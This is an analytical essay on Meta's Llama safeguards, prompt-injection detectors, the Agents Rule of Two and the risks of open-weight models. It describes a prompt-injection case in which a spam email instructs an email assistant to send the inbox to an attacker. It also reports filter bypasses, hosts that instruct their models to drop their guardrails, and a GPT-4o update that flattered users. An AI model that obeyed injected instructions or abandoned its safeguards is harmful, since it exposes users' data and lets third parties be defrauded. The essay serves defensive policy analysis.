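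Other detectors have the opposite weakness. PIGuard was one of the two best at spotting prompt injections in tests by Waibl and colleagues, and it wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless text. But in *AutoDojo* (2026), adding it to an agent built on DeepSeek-v4-Pro reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set, but fewer than 10% of those attacks had worked on the unprotected model.

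One likely reason is that an agent reads many pieces of text during a single task, and a false alarm on any of them can ruin the task. With a false positive rate of 1% and twenty independent checks, about 18% of tasks would have at least one false alarm. A developer therefore has to test a detector inside the finished agent, since its score on a list of prompts may be a poor guide to how much it will disrupt the agent's work.

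### Limits on what an agent may do

Even an attack success rate of 1.75% is too high for some uses. A fraudster can send a hundred malicious emails to the same mailbox for almost nothing. If each email had an independent 1.75% chance of taking over the agent that reads it, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 83%.

Six months after LlamaCon, Meta published a rule that limits the damage when detection fails. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Until developers can detect it reliably, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

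- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a spam message containing instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant can read strangers' mail, see the inbox and send messages, so removing any one of these abilities blocks the theft. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or have the user approve each message to a new recipient.

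The restrictions an agent needs depend on what it is for. Meta suggests that a travel assistant, which needs both the web and the customer's details, should ask before it books or pays. An agent that researches topics on the web can fill in forms freely if it runs in a sealed browser without access to the user's accounts. An agent that changes a company's internal code can work quickly if it reads only material from trusted authors.

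A filter makes a successful attack less likely, and the Rule of Two reduces what an attacker can do after getting past it. Meta presents the two as complementary and points developers to LlamaFirewall for detection. The combination is much more convincing than a filter alone because it still limits the damage when the classifier misses a new attack.

The rule can block useful work and leaves some risks in place. An email assistant that reads only friends' messages cannot answer a new customer, and an attacker may control a friend's account. Meta warns that users who see too many approval requests may start clicking "yes" without reading them. The rule also does not address agent mistakes that no attacker caused, or people who deliberately use an agent to send spam.

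Meta expects the rule to suit some popular uses poorly, such as agents that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. It is researching whether oversight agents and LlamaFirewall could approve actions instead. Approval would then depend on a fallible detector, which the rule had avoided.

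## Whether optional safeguards are enough

Llama Guard, LlamaFirewall and the Rule of Two have an effect only if a developer chooses to use them. The first articles about the LlamaCon release barely mentioned this. SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* listed the tools and quoted nobody outside Meta. Infosecurity Magazine did much the same but added one outside opinion.

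### How experts received the tools

Jeff Boudier, who is responsible for product and growth at Hugging Face, wrote on LinkedIn that Llama Guard 4 was the "best thing out of LlamaCon". Hugging Face distributes the guard and had been a partner in Purple Llama, so he was hardly neutral. On May 14, TheSequence's newsletter article *Llama Firewall is the LLM Security Framework We Should All be Using* (2025) endorsed LlamaFirewall, the agent tool, in its title. *Cybersecurity for Agents* was also favorable, partly because LlamaFirewall showed that small, older kinds of classifier are still useful. Few named experts seem to have judged the release in public, and those who did treated the tools as products for developers.

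In December 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, published its *Meta Transparency Report*. The researchers gave Meta credit for offering Llama Guard to outside developers, but they did not count it among the protections trained into Llama 4 because it is a separate model that checks prompts and responses. They also gave Meta no credit for disclosing how well Llama 4's own protections work or how Meta handles reports of misuse. A zero in this index means that Meta published too little, and doesn't show that the protections are weak.

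Some of the best-known criticism predates the tools. On December 8, 2023, the day after the Purple Llama launch, the software developer Simon Willison complained on his blog that Meta's launch material had mentioned prompt injection only once and had wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. That description fits a jailbreak instead. Willison suspected that Meta had said so little because, like everyone else, it had no idea how to fix the problem.

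Meta has since corrected the description. By July 2024 it described prompt injection as a model confusing trusted instructions with untrusted input, and it had released Prompt Guard to detect it. In October 2025 Meta called the problem unsolved, which supports Willison's hunch. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed that admission and the Rule of Two, which Meta had based partly on his warning about agents that can leak private data. He preferred Meta's version because it also covers agents that change things, for example by deleting files. He remained doubtful about filters, and cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past all twelve published defenses tested, most of them more than 90% of the time.

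### A bank and a fraudster

These judgments concern people who want protection, but third parties are also affected. Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* distinguishes risks to third parties from risks to developers or their users.

Suppose a bank puts a Llama chatbot on its website. If a customer provokes the chatbot into abuse, or a poisoned document makes it reveal account details, the bank loses money and trust, so it has good reason to install filters and keep them up to date. A fraudster downloads the same model at home to write messages that appear to come from the bank. A working filter would block those messages, so he doesn't install one. His target, a pensioner with an account at the bank, has never used a Llama model, and the bank's filters can't protect her from his messages, however accurate they are.

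The recommendations in *CyberSecEval 3* fit this division. For phishing and help with hacking, Meta advises cloud companies that host Llama to monitor how customers use it and to install Llama Guard 3. It has no equivalent advice for cases where the attacker hosts the model, and relies instead on its finding that the model adds little to what an attacker can already do. The paper also classifies a model's willingness to assist in cyberattacks as a risk to developers, although the person attacked will often be a third party. A guard can reduce that risk only if someone other than the attacker, such as the bank, controls access to the model.

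Meta wrote in the paper that it expected developers to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments" of Llama 3. That is reasonable to expect of banks, but not necessarily of every developer.

### The optional download

*Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer in November 2024, five months before LlamaCon, called that expectation wishful thinking. It followed a Reuters report that the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools. Meta had replied that its usage policy did not allow this. Transformer objected that the policy lacks effective enforcement and that the "safety layer" is an "optional download". Its reporter asked Meta how it enforces the policy, got no answer, and could find no public case of enforcement. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals that Meta trained into the model, so the fraudster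 can avoid both levels of protection.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues make the same point more mildly in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026). The 22 researchers include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face. They call external filters "very valuable" to release alongside an open model, but "trivial" for anyone with access to the model to disable, so they leave filters out of their list of safeguards specific to open weights.

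Meta's defenders could reply that most people who run Llama are more like the bank. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, partly supports this, saying that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. A free filter in thousands of honest applications prevents real harm, including harm from hostile customers. But the proportion of honest users is a poor guide to the total damage, because one fraudster can write to many pensioners. The report still identifies highly motivated attackers as a concern.

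Developers who want safeguards may also fail to put them in place. In November 2023, a month before Purple Llama, New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) warned that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers", and that even well-meaning ones might struggle. The think tank wanted Meta's use guide to work through specific cases. It also suggested defining an application's purpose narrowly as a simple safeguard. A chatbot that answers only questions about colleges can refuse a request for a chlorine gas recipe as off topic, without judging whether it is dangerous. Meta's later tools make it easier to protect an application, but developers still have to do the work.

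### What hosting services can do

A company that runs or protects other people's applications could do some of that work for them. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, has built Llama Guard 3 into a firewall in front of its customers' AI applications. Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that a customer can block or log unsafe prompts without changing the application's code. Their example is a financial company that wants its chatbot to answer only financial questions. To avoid delays, the firewall stops waiting for its checks after two seconds and acts on whatever results it has. When Cloudflare announced the feature, the firewall checked prompts but not responses.

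This makes protection much easier for the bank and is good evidence that Meta's tools spread beyond the developers who download them. The customer still has to switch the protection on. A service that runs the model could go further and monitor every customer, but a fraudster can avoid such services by running the model on his own computer.

The security firms SentinelOne and Censys studied some of the open models running outside those services. For 293 days they scanned the internet for computers running open models through Ollama, a popular program for running them on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting exposes it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries. Llama was the most common family of models, and nearly half of the hosts could use tools. About a third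 of the hosts were on home and telecom networks, where there may be no hosting company to add a filter or shut the model down. The researchers could not classify the network for 16 to 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

At least 201 hosts, about one in 900, gave the model standard instructions to drop its guardrails. The true number is probably higher because the researchers could read the instructions on only some of the machines. The scan would also miss a fraudster whose computer was closed to outsiders, so it doesn't measure how many people misuse Llama.

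A third kind of operator, besides the bank and the fraudster, leaves a model open to the internet. This person may mean no harm, but a stranger can use the model to write phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. An optional filter could protect third parties here because the owner does not want to help the criminal, although a password would be better. However, people who have not noticed that their model is public are unlikely to have installed LlamaFirewall.

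In January 2026, Reuters asked Meta about developers' responsibility for the abuse of open models. A spokesperson declined to answer and pointed to the Llama Protection tools and the use guide (*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, 2026). Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that labs are not responsible for every misuse but must anticipate foreseeable harms, document risks, and provide tools and guidance. By that standard, Meta has done well on tools, but its record on documentation is weaker, given the Stanford scores.

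### Releases that nobody can recall

Casper and colleagues add that nobody can monitor or recall every copy of an open model, and that better filters would not solve either problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version, but it could not do the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Meta can publish a better Llama Guard at any time, but the improvement reaches only those who install it.

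Criminals also use closed models, and Transformer concedes that people can jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But a company that runs its own model can block a new jailbreak and ban the account, so the attacker has to keep finding new methods. The comparison therefore shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse, but it doesn't show that open and closed releases are equally risky, and for some harms they clearly aren't. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) names modified open image generators as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These are a different kind of model from Llama, but the people misusing them evidently found open weights more useful.

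None of these critics concludes that companies should keep all weights private. Transformer says the benefits of openness might well outweigh the downsides. Casper and colleagues want a mixture of open and closed development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed. The permanence of a release is a reason to know more about a model beforehand, but it is only a weak argument against releasing a model that could do no serious harm in anyone's hands.

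### Testing the model an attacker would use

In July 2024, about a week after Meta released Llama 3.1, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, gave Meta credit for testing the model voluntarily but wrote that it had "essentially run a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". As far as the group could tell, Meta had tested only the version with its safety training intact. The group saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether the model could help with biological weapons once someone removed that training.

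Meta had done better than this for phishing. Its phishing test in *CyberSecEval 3* used a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3, without the usual safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. That answers the objection for phishing but not for biological weapons. Meta also acknowledged in the paper that its test of automated hacking did not explore further training of the model, which might have made an attacker more successful. Meta has in effect accepted the center's point, because since April 2026 its procedure for open releases has included training a model further in the dangerous subject before testing it.

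The phishing test also supports the best argument for Meta's position, that a release should be judged by the risk it adds to what criminals already have. A language model played the victims, and four people rated a sample of the conversations for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 2.62, GPT-4 Turbo 2.90 and the open model Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. An automated judge rated another open model, Qwen 2 72B, significantly more successful than Llama at phishing the simulated victims. If that rating is right, fraudsters in July 2024 could already download a model that was better at phishing, and keeping Llama closed would have done little to protect their targets.

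The argument is strong when the alternative is also an open model, but weaker when the alternative is GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI can monitor its customers and ban them, so a closed model that is equally good at phishing is less useful to a criminal.

Measuring the added risk is also hard. Meta asked 62 of its employees, half of them security experts, to attempt hacking challenges first without Llama 3.1 405B and then with it. The novices completed 22% more phases with the model's help, but results varied so much between people that the difference was not statistically significant. The results suggest that a dramatic improvement is unlikely, but Meta acknowledges that the study could detect only large effects, so a modest improvement remains possible.

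Small additions can also accumulate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its August 2025 release. On questions about hands-on biological work, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading Chinese open models did about as well. Compared with those models, gpt-oss-120b added little. But the best models in the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the whole group had become capable even though each release could look harmless compared with the one before.

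Casper and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) acknowledge that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, though they think waiting for it would be a serious mistake. They also complained in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Without such an assessment, outsiders have to take the claim of low added risk largely on trust.

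In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say developers should set more cautious limits for open releases than for closed ones, because filters and monitoring are largely lost once the weights are released. They work for the safety organization Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself. Meta instead applies the same risk standards to open and closed models and makes the tests harder for open ones. Either method could work if the tests come close to what a capable attacker would do.

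Tse and colleagues also note that the largest open models are expensive to run and modify, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. That is less reassuring for models like Muse Glimmer, which runs on a home computer.

### Protections that stay with the weights

Critics have proposed several measures that a user cannot simply leave out. Casper and colleagues discuss four main ones and acknowledge their limits.

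**Filtering training data** means removing dangerous material before the model learns from it. In recent experiments, filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and the models resisted later attempts to teach them harmful behavior. In one experiment, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found its version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The method seems to work best for whole fields of science and poorly for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Even a model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject can answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook.

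Meta's warning about removing too much unsafe material applies less to weapons than to sexual content, which the clinic and the children's tutor both need their model to understand. Hacking falls in between, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering is nearly useless against fraud, because a message that impersonates a bank is ordinary polite prose, and a model that couldn't write one would also struggle to write to the bank's real customers.

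**Tamper-resistant training** is meant to make protections survive further training. Developers often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack these methods, the best last only several hundred training steps, and the stronger ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the aim is to make undoing it burdensome. They are unsure whether requiring even thousands of steps would be a serious obstacle, since those can be quick and cheap.

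**Testing modified models** shows a company what it would be releasing, though it does not prevent misuse. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. Meta adopted the same idea in its 2026 procedure. Choosing which modifications to test is difficult because a model that withstands one form of tampering may fail against another, and trying every combination would cost too much. There is no standard set of tests yet, so a company could pass by guarding only against the attacks it expects to run.

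**Staged release** gives a model to a small group, or offers it through a service the company controls, before anyone can download it. The company can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Özcan and colleagues propose a related system of tiers, in which a company opens a model further only as it demonstrates safety. Technical compromises, such as keeping part of the model on the company's server, slow the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part. Encrypting the whole model is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of Muse Glimmer's size. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses the control that made the earlier stages useful.

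Companies report using few of these measures. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, none of them Meta's. Six mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety, one reported tests of a modified model, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some companies may do more than they publish, but Casper and colleagues point out that private companies have little incentive to develop these protections. A bank will choose a model with a good filter because the filter protects the bank, but tamper resistance mainly protects people like the pensioner, who don't choose the model.
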